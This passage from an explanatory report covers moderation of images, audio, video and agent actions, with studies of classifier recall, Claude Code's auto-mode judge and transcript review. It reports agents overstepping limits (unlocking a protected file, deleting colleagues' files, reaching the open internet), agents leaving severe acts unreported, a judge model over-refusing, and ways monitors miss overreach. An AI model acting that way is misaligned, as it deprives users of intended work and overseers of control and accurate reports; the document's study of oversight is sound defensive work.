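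The threshold explains more of the misses. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also measured how well each tool ranks images, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. OpenAI's tool had an AUC of 0.92 for sexual content and 0.95 for self-harm, even though its recall for self-harm was only 14.9%. It usually scored harmful images higher than harmless ones, but often below the threshold of 0.5. An operator could catch many more of them by lowering the threshold.

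For stereotypes, all three tools had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.49, so changing the threshold wouldn't help. At least two of them, OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma, weren't built to detect stereotypes and have no category for them, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the highest score from any category instead. An operator whose policy forbids stereotyped images needs another way to find them, perhaps a judge model with a written rule and good examples.

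Automated tools also miss some harmful text inside images. Generated lettering may be misspelt, distorted or rotated, so a tool may fail to read a hateful slogan that a person would recognise.

### Why both results can be right

OpenAI's 99% for sexual content and the outside test's 30% measure different systems. The outside test used the company's free tool for developers, not the safeguards in ChatGPT. That tool runs a model from September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It received only the finished picture, and its score had to reach a threshold of 0.5. ChatGPT has a newer monitor that reasons about policy, and it can also refuse a request before generating a picture.

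The two tests also used different images and labels. OpenAI tested images from its own generator, and an automated grader labeled them according to OpenAI's policies. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested images from other companies' models, and people labeled them using a broader definition of harm. An image that OpenAI's policies allow could therefore count as a miss in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test but as safe in OpenAI's.

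The 1.09% figure also has a different denominator from recall, because it is a share of all adversarial prompts, including the 77% that produced safe images. The closest comparison is between the two checks of finished images. OpenAI's monitor for Images 2.0 missed 12.7% of violating images across all categories, while the free tool missed 69.6% of sexual images. The gap is still large, but no outside group has published a test of both tools on the same human-labelled images, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to OpenAI's monitor being better.

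A company that builds its own image service and relies on the free tool will probably get results closer to those of the outside test. Adding a check on requests would cut the share of sexual images that get through from about 70% to 16%, if that check were as good as OpenAI's and its misses were independent of the tool's.

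## Reviewing speech, sound and video

Operators usually review speech and video with the tools they already have for text and images. Software transcribes the speech, and a text classifier scores the transcript. For a video, the software also extracts some still frames, and an image classifier scores them. The operator needs no new classifiers and can apply the same written rules to all its products.

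OpenAI's free moderation service doesn't classify audio, so developers who want to use it on a recording or a video have to use this method. The frames get only a partial check. OpenAI lists harassment, hate and illicit advice among the categories that work only on text, and an image sent without text scores 0 for them. A frame showing a banner with a clearly legible hateful slogan would therefore score 0 for hate.

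### What a transcript leaves out

"I know where you live" can be a threat from a stalker or a helpful remark from a friend offering a lift. The transcript is the same in both cases, and often only the tone distinguishes them.

Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, collected 32,561 short English recordings and noted whether any harm came from the words, the delivery or both. Delivery covers intonation, pace, emotion and sounds such as moaning. Of the 16,232 harmful clips, 6,728 were harmful through delivery alone. A reviewer who read only transcripts could therefore have found at most 59% of the harmful clips, even with perfect transcripts and judgement.

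That limit applies only to this collection. Ba and colleagues sought out such clips, and made 12,816 of the recordings with a speech synthesiser. Their categories also include sarcasm and horror, which few operators forbid. An operator that bans only threats and sexual content would probably miss less by reading transcripts, though it would still miss something.

A transcript also omits the speaker's identity. "I am withdrawing from the election" is harmless in most voices, but not in a clone of a candidate's voice. Sexual talk that a policy allows between adults becomes a serious violation if one of the voices is a child's. The transcript may also leave out gunfire and screams.

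Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, describe a classifier designed to fill these gaps. One part works on the recording itself and scores it for a child's voice, a public figure's voice, and sounds such as gunfire or screaming. The other part transcribes the speech and scores the text for risks such as fraud or sexual content. The two run in parallel, and written rules then combine their scores. One rule might be:

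block if (child's voice ≥ 0.7) and (sexual content ≥ 0.7)

A clip that scores 0.9 for a child's voice and 0.8 for sexual content fails this rule, but it would pass if the second score were 0.2. An adult reading an erotic story also passes. The operator can change the rule or its thresholds without retraining either part. Transcription software makes mistakes, so Kang and colleagues trained the text part on sentences that they had converted to speech and then transcribed.

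On clips that combined a risky voice with risky words, AudioGuard identified both correctly 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Google's Gemini 3, used as a judge model, and 29% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. The general models often interpreted the words correctly but failed to identify whose voice it was. The test favours AudioGuard, however, because Kang and colleagues kept only harmful clips that a transcript check had let through. On four test sets from other groups, AudioGuard averaged 88% and Gemini 3 84%.

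### Audio classifiers on other people's recordings

Ba and colleagues tested six systems on their own collection of recordings and on an older one, DeToxy-B. Two of the systems, their own ToxiAlert and the older DeToxy, had been trained on the newer collection. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| System | Accuracy on their own collection | Recall on DeToxy-B | False positive rate on DeToxy-B |
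|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 86.3% | 80.9% | 36% |
| DeToxy | 85.7% | 67.8% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 29.5% | 10% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 64.5% | 48.5% | 10% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 60.4% | 6.9% | 1% |
| NetEase Yidun | 50.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Yidun, a commercial audio moderation service, was 50.5% accurate on the first collection. Half of those clips are harmless, so it would have scored about the same by never flagging anything. On DeToxy-B it found one harmful clip in 500. Its own rules probably differ a lot from the categories in these tests, but an operator that bought it for English speech without testing it first could end up with almost no review.

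ToxiAlert has the opposite problem. Its false positive rate is 36% when judged by DeToxy-B's labels, so it would wrongly flag about 3.6 million of the imagined service's outputs a day. Some of those flags may be right, because the labels are based only on the words. Harmless words in a menacing voice count as acceptable, but ToxiAlert is meant to detect menace. The published scores don't show how many of its false alarms are of this kind.

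### Reviewing a live conversation

The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature chained three models. One transcribed the user's speech, another wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. This was slow, but it let the operator review the whole reply as text before anyone heard it. Newer models produce the sound directly.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) explains that the system checks both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation. When it detects something potentially unsafe, it can redirect or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or show support resources on screen. In higher-risk cases it can end the call. For harder questions, GPT-Live consults another model in the background, and that model's safeguards apply to the work it does.

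A check of this kind always comes slightly late, unless the operator delays the sound. Suppose a service checks speech in two-second pieces, each about five words long at a typical rate of roughly 150 words a minute. If it plays the sound immediately, the user hears the whole piece and whatever follows it until the check finishes. To keep the user from hearing any of the piece, the service has to delay the sound by two seconds plus the time the check takes. The table uses the processing times per clip that Kang and colleagues measured.

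| Check | Processing time | Words heard if nothing is delayed | Delay needed to stop them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 1.4 seconds | 9 | 3.4 seconds |
| GPT-Audio | 2.5 seconds | 11 | 4.5 seconds |
| Gemini 3 | 3.2 seconds | 13 | 5.2 seconds |

(AudioGuard ran on a local computer and the other two over the internet, which accounts for some of the difference.)

Even the shortest of these delays would ruin a conversation. GPT-4o, OpenAI's voice model of 2024, took 0.32 seconds to respond on average, about as long as a person does. If a model generates speech faster than it plays, the operator has some time to check the words still waiting to be played. A model like GPT-Live probably has fewer words waiting, since it keeps adjusting to what the user says.

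The harm nine words can do depends on the subject. They are rarely enough to explain how to make a weapon, so cutting off a dangerous explanation after one sentence prevents most of the harm. But a slur takes one word, and a sentence encouraging someone to kill themselves may take five. To prevent these, the operator has to rely mainly on training the model not to say them, or accept a delay once the user's words suggest the conversation is heading toward them.

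Developers who rely on OpenAI's moderation scores have even less opportunity to intervene. When a model streams its response, OpenAI supplies the scores only after the full output is available, and by then a voice application may have finished speaking.

It is hard to say how well GPT-Live's live checks work, because its system card gives no figures for how many harmful passages they catch or how many harmless ones they interrupt. The tests in the card measure how safely the model itself responds, and the external and internal testers attacked it with the system-level safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week by voice or dictation, so even a low rate of wrongful interruptions would affect many of them.

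Many tests of voice models miss the same things as the reviews. For GPT-4o, OpenAI converted written safety tests into speech, played them to the model and, in most cases, scored only the text of its answers. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) acknowledges that this misses background noises, sound effects and unexpected voices. If a model says polite words in a cruel tone, a check based on the transcript passes the answer, and a test based on the transcript counts that pass as correct.

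### Keeping a model to its own voice

OpenAI built one check for GPT-4o that analyzed the audio itself. During testing, the model had occasionally imitated the voice of the person it was talking to. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI allowed only a few preset voices and trained a classifier to check, as the model spoke, whether its speech matched the chosen voice. If it didn't, the system blocked the output.

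In OpenAI's tests, the classifier had 100% recall, and its precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages. Its precision was probably lower in real conversations because such slips were rare. OpenAI also warned that the classifier might cut off too many non-English conversations.

This is much easier than judging tone, because the classifier only had to decide whether two voices were the same, and it had good samples of the correct voice. An operator who wants to stop users from cloning a stranger's voice has no such sample unless the stranger provides one.

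GPT-Live also uses preset voices, nine of them in ChatGPT, and has safeguards against imitating real people. Testers found that it already followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation before any extra work. The system card and launch post don't describe the safeguards in detail or mention the old classifier, so it isn't clear whether a later version of that classifier still runs.

### How many frames are enough

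A video reviewer who looks at one frame a second can miss anything that happens between frames. Suppose a clip contains half a second of prohibited material at an unknown point. If the software takes one frame every second, there is a 50% chance that one of them falls within that half-second. With two frames a second, one always does. For material lasting *d* seconds and a rate of *f* frames a second, the chance is:

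chance of catching it = *d* × *f*, up to a maximum of 100%

If each of the imagined service's 10,000 daily breaches were a clip of this kind, sampling one frame a second would miss every incriminating frame in 5,000 of them, and improving the image classifier would not help detect those clips.

Some reviewers take a fixed number of frames from each video instead. Eight frames from a 15-second clip would include the half-second 27% of the time, but eight frames from a one-minute video would include it only 7% of the time. A fixed number keeps costs predictable, but it makes brief content easier to hide in longer videos.

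Doubling the frame rate nearly doubles the cost of review. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the cost of having several models review 1,500 videos. Pictures and video made up more than 90% of the cost for every model. With GPT-4o they came to $381 out of $419, so twice as many frames would have brought the total to about $800.

Checking more frames creates more chances of a false alarm, as checking more tokens does in a streamed answer. Suppose an image classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000, and a single flagged frame blocks the video. If the errors were independent, checking 15 frames per clip would block 1.5% of harmless clips, and checking 30 would block 3.0%. On the imagined service, that would raise the number of harmless clips blocked each day from about 149,000 to 295,000. The real increase would be smaller, because neighbouring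 frames look alike and the classifier tends to make the same mistake on both.

Levi and colleagues first sampled one frame a second, but many of the frames were nearly identical. They switched to software that detects cuts and takes frames from each new shot. This leaves fewer frames to review, and it should catch a half-second shot spliced into a cartoon unless the software is set to ignore shots that short. It is weaker when the camera keeps running. If a man briefly raises a knife at someone during a long shot of a kitchen, no cut triggers a new frame, so the sampled frames may not show the knife.

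Even many still frames from a video can fail to show what happened. If one frame shows a man and a woman at the top of a staircase and another shows the woman at the bottom, she may have fallen or he may have pushed her. A frame of someone on the ground followed by one of them standing suggests a rescue, while the reverse order suggests an assault, so a reviewer who gets the frames without their times may not be able to tell which happened.

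### Sound and picture together

Suppose a video shows a burning mosque while a voice says "They had it coming." The sentence is harmless in a transcript, and the footage could come from the news, but together they celebrate the attack. An operator that sends the transcript to one classifier and the frames to another, then blocks the video if either flags it, will let it through.

One remedy is to have a single model that accepts both sound and video review the whole clip. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, had three such models judge 32,592 generated clips with sound, and planned to use the majority verdict. All three agreed on only 62.29% of the clips. People who looked at the results found that the models had failed to recognise harm that arose from sound and picture together.

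Jiang and colleagues therefore had three trained experts label every clip. The experts were unanimous on 96.26% of the clips, with a kappa of 0.933. At 30 seconds a clip, the labelling would have taken them about 815 hours in total.

Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, so 62% is less impressive than it sounds. If the judges made independent mistakes, 62% unanimity would mean each was right about 85% of the time and the majority about 94% of the time. But mistakes about joint meaning are probably shared, like those of labellers who don't know what the juice box means, so the judges' accuracy could be lower than these figures.

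The experts' agreement may also slightly overstate how reliably people review clips. The experts judged only whether each clip showed the specific harm its prompt was meant to produce, which is a narrower question than whether it breaks any of an operator's rules. Still, the gap is large enough that an operator shouldn't use judge models to supply reference labels for video with sound until it has compared their labels with people's on a sample.

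### The checks in Sora 2

Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released in September 2025, remains a useful example because the company published figures for both kinds of error. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), classifiers first screened the text and images in each request and blocked requests that appeared to break policy. After generation, the system checked frames of the video, written descriptions of its scenes and a transcript of its sound. It used a classifier for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies, and could block the finished video before release. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to Sora's public feed.

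OpenAI tested the checks with videos from a version of the model that hadn't learned to refuse.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Acceptable videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
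| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

Self-harm has both the highest recall and the most wrongful blocks, which suggests that OpenAI deliberately set a low threshold for it. If the violence figures applied to the imagined service, and all its breaches were violent videos, the checks would stop 9,510 of them a day and wrongly block about 300,000 acceptable videos. Ordinary users would probably face fewer wrongful blocks, because the test prompts came from people trying to find weaknesses, so even the acceptable videos were likely to resemble forbidden ones.

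The card's checks on sound all relied on transcripts. A scene description could still have mentioned a scream, but the card doesn't claim that any part of the system analysed tone or non-verbal sound. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published six months later, still described scanning transcripts of generated speech, along with blocking attempts to imitate living musicians. It conceded that perfect protection is difficult for audio. OpenAI had also made its video policies stricter than its image policies, because video is more realistic and adds motion and sound.

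OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for developers' access. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* attributes the closure to broader cuts to projects that used a lot of computing power, and reports that OpenAI now plans to bring Sora back.

Other companies continue to release video generators. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, announced in November 2026, generates and edits clips of up to 15 seconds and costs 30% less than before (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* advertises that the model can create from any kind of input, so operators of such tools need to review uploaded recordings and videos as well as written requests. Lower prices will probably give them more to review. A 15-second clip is short enough to check at two frames a second,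 since that makes only 30 frames.

### Results on ordinary videos

Most of these tests used clips made or selected to be difficult. Two groups tested general models on videos from social media and got very different results.

Levi and colleagues compared AI models with professional reviewers at identifying videos that advertisers would want to avoid, using 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The categories were drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and content for children. Reviewers considered only the first minute of each video. The best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its smaller version, reached an F1 of 0.91, against 0.98 for the professionals. A senior colleague scored the professionals by checking a sample of their verdicts, which is a more lenient test than comparing them with independent labels.

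Human reviewers cost $974 for the whole set, and the smaller Gemini model cost $28. At those rates, reviewing 10 million videos a day would cost about $6.5 million a day with people and $185,000 with the model. The prices are from 2025 and have probably fallen, but video still costs far more to review than text. GPT-5.2 could check 10 million written exchanges for $9,500.

The pictures made little difference in two of the three categories. Adding the video to the text raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 from 0.90 to 0.91 for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and left it at 0.90 for children's content. For death, injury and conflict, F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.91. In 89% of the unsuitable videos, the reviewers had found signs of the problem in more than one place, such as the title and the picture, so a model that missed one sign could often use another. Words also misled the models. Two of them classified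 a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer" as drug content.

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, got much worse results with a newer model. Native speakers labeled 300 TikTok videos from feeds in France, Italy and Sweden, using 13 categories of harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the same videos from three kinds of input. Its agreement with the native speakers, measured by kappa, was 0.17 with only the caption and a transcript, 0.38 with the whole video, and 0.42 with eight frames, the caption and the transcript. Using eight frames cost half as much as using the whole video.

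With 300 videos, the difference between 0.38 and 0.42 could easily be chance, and the caption may have helped the version with frames and text. But there is no sign that the model made good use of motion when given the whole video. It did call 3 to 12 percentage points more videos harmful in each group, especially for sexually suggestive or shocking pictures, while the version with frames and text found more harassment.

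Levi and colleagues' scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.77, so the older model agreed with people far better in their study than the newer one did in Saffari and Pierri's. Much of the difference comes from the questions. People agree more readily about concrete things than about matters of judgement, which is also why labellers agree more about nudity than about "disturbing" images. Levi and colleagues asked questions such as "Does the video feature alcohol?", while the most common kind of harm the newer model reported on TikTok was sexually suggestive content.

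A judge model may also fail to return a verdict. Google's safety filters blocked 1.1% of Saffari and Pierri's videos, which made the most explicit harms seem rarer than they were. On the imagined service, the same rate would leave 110,000 outputs a day without a verdict, eleven times the number of breaches. Levi and colleagues avoided this by turning the filters off where the supplier allowed it. Where that isn't possible, the operator should treat a blocked video as flagged and send it to a person, because a system that counted it as safe would release some of the worst material it produces.

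## Reviewing what agents do

An agent's output includes everything it does to reach its answer. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, the parallel copies of a project in which people try out changes. The agent deletes 30 branches, including some that belong to colleagues, and reports that it has finished. A reviewer could judge the delete command before it runs, read the transcript later, or check the project at the end.

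| Task | What the reviewer judges | Harm the reviewer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | One proposed command | The action itself, even if nobody could undo it |
| Reading the transcript | Every step, after the run | Repeats, and further damage from what has already happened |
| Checking the final product | The finished code, file or answer | Harm from using or releasing faulty work |

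If an agent's command would delete a branch that has no backup, only a review before the command runs can save the branch. Someone who reads the transcript the next day can still restore branches that do have backups, warn colleagues and correct the agent's instructions. Checking the finished product is a good way to find its faults, such as a bug in new code, but it may reveal little about what else the agent did.

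In an example from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an agent was rewriting part of a program and came across a read-only file. Under the project's instructions, such files were protected. The agent looked up the file's permissions, unlocked it, made its edits and never mentioned the lock. A person checking the finished code would see an ordinary edit.

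The agent's own report is a poor substitute for the transcript. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes 80 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that put obstacles in its way, such as a missing web page. In 53 of the runs, the agent did or attempted something of medium or high severity, and it didn't report 32% of these acts to the user. The obstacles probably made such behaviour more common than it is in everyday work.

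### Asking the user

Coding agents have usually paused to ask the user for approval. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object to some requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

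Anthropic tested people's vigilance directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

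The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers caught only 5.2% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

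Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions progressed, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

A gap of 75 percentage points is much too large to be chance, but the design leaves its size in real work uncertain. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the post announcing that the product would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, though people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The swapped command also probably had little to do with the task, which would have made it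 easier for auto mode to catch, since auto mode compares each action with the user's request.

The most important missing number is how many safe commands auto mode would have wrongly blocked in the same sessions, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through prompts miss most dangerous commands, but it isn't enough on its own to show that auto mode is a good replacement.

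Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, it found a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often such actions occur across all sessions.

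### How the automated check decides

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains the mechanism and reports how often it wrongly blocks actions. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely, because that changes nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because developers can review the edits through version control, which records every change. A judge model checks other actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

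The judge first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the judge evaluates the same action again, reasoning at length. If the second verdict is also to block, the action doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user.

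The judge sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving something. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because they may contain hostile text from a web page.

| Test set | One-word verdict only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
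| 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removes most of the wrongful blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If all of the imagined service's 10 million daily outputs were tool calls and 10,000 of them overstepped, the check would, at these rates, stop 8,300 of those, miss 1,700 and wrongly block about 40,000 acceptable actions. Its precision would be 17%. Such low precision is more tolerable here than in a chatbot, because an agent usually needs only one retry after a wrongful block.

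The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the user hadn't agreed to.

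Anthropic has since given the judge more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research tested the change by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A test of prompt injection gives little evidence of how well the check works, because attacks rarely succeeded even without it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the check switched off.

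Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, reports a block in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic calls "evidence it's doing real work". False alarms could equally explain that figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Why an outside test found an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software operations tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits weren't. They labelled 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported.

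The exemption for edits inside the project explains part of the gap, because 36.8% of the actions never reached the judge. For example, when the usual command for deleting old files was unavailable, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state. On those clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the overreach. On the 160 actions that the judge did review, it missed 70.3% of the overreach and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions. The exemption therefore accounts for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between 17% and 81%.

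Most of the rest comes from the tasks. Anthropic's 52 cases arose in ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately made their requests ambiguous. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of three products and examined what had gone wrong. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposes deleting someone else's and the permission check approves the deletion.

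Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that were not in the user's request or anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence stating the missing rule to each request and resubmitted the same actions.

| Product | Overreach missed | Acceptable actions blocked | Overreach missed, rule stated | Acceptable actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
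| OpenAI's Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

Without the rule, Claude Code's check blocked 46% of the overreaching actions and 37% of the acceptable ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 overreaching actions in three rounds.

It is fair to count a miss even when nobody had told the judge the rule, because Anthropic instructs the judge to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example from the engineering post, a user asks an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent guesses which job the user means. The check is supposed to block this. A judge that followed Anthropic's instructions would have stopped more of the ambiguous actions, but it would also have interrupted more often. An operator whose users write vague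 requests should expect a miss rate well above 17%.

Switching to a stronger judge didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more overreach. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests that needed reasoning, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 acceptable actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

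Stating the rule also changed what the agents tried to do. With the original requests, between 13 and 54 of each product's 128 tasks ended with changes beyond what the answer key allowed. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the rules included, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But those rules were complete, because the researchers took them from the answer key. Real users will forget some rules, so an operator probably has to put common limits in a standing policy, such as "touch only the files of the person asking".

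Even a complete rule doesn't help a judge that can't see what a command affects. For example, a command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show whose job it is. In a common test procedure run with several models, judges given the rules but not the command results missed 60% of the wrongful job cancellations, while judges given both missed 4%. Anthropic withholds those results to keep out hostile text, which trades some accuracy for security. Trusted software could instead look up each job's owner and pass only that fact to the judge.

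Codex rates both how far the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. With the rules stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, mostly because the damage seemed small or reversible. An operator that wants its limits obeyed has to include in the check's instructions that low risk doesn't excuse breaking them.

### Choosing and scanning transcripts

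Reading the transcript is the only way to discover some overreach, but people at AI companies read only a tiny share of transcripts, so an operator has to choose them well. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend combining random samples with deliberate ones. They wrote their guide mainly for tests of AI systems, where every run has a score. A reviewer might pick out:

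- some successes and some failures, including runs that only just passed;
- unusually long runs, and runs that stopped close to a limit;
- runs with error messages;
- successes in suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut;
- runs in which an agent solved a hard task after failing easier ones.

An agent's ordinary work has no score, but reviewers could instead use whether the user accepted, corrected or undid the result. To cover more runs, they can read only the start and end of some, or a few turns before and after a suspicious event.

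A "permission denied" message is a particularly good place to start, since the agent must then stop or find a way around the restriction. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* distinguishes between inspecting a restriction and bypassing it. An agent did nothing wrong if it looked up a file's permissions and then reported the problem, but it did if it changed the permissions to complete a refused edit. Software can search every transcript for a refused edit followed by a permission change and send only the matches to a person.

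Simple searches are much less reliable for behaviour that agents can express in many ways. To find out whether models were doing badly in a cybersecurity test because they refused to take part, Dubois and colleagues searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This turned up a few cases, but reading the transcripts showed that many refusals used other words. A judge model can search by meaning instead, provided someone has first compared its verdicts with people's on a sample.

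*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage search of 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Anthropic's previous search had missed one of the four because the roughly 141,000 transcripts it scanned did not include the relevant ones. An AI agent that helped collect the transcripts had overlooked a group of runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. An operator can guard against this by comparing its list of runs with its list of transcripts before scanning, which is much easier than improving a scanner.

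### Summaries that link to the steps

A good summary should help people review long runs, especially if each statement links to the step that supports it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants who worked at a large technology company.

In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and checked its work using its normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The agent gave a wrong answer in 10 of the 12 completed attempts. In six of them, it had made up an estimate because it couldn't find the youth price, and only three participants noticed.

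The researchers then tried three shorter displays for finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a written summary with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and any assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist, which also took longest. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. Several people accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach looked reasonable, even though it had carried out one of the steps incorrectly.

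For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the step behind it. Each participant judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
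| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts are calculated from the published averages. People were faster with the new display, but they recognised the same number of wrong answers as before. The two extra correct judgements came from people rejecting fewer right answers. People were also noticeably more confident than before when they accepted a wrong answer.

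One likely reason is that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the reader saw a green tick. The study was also too small to rule out a modest improvement. Still, an operator that introduces such a display should test it on some runs with known errors, because reviewers' confidence doesn't show whether they are catching more of them.

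### What developers do in practice

Professional developers take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers, in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. They put most of their effort into setting limits, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the result.

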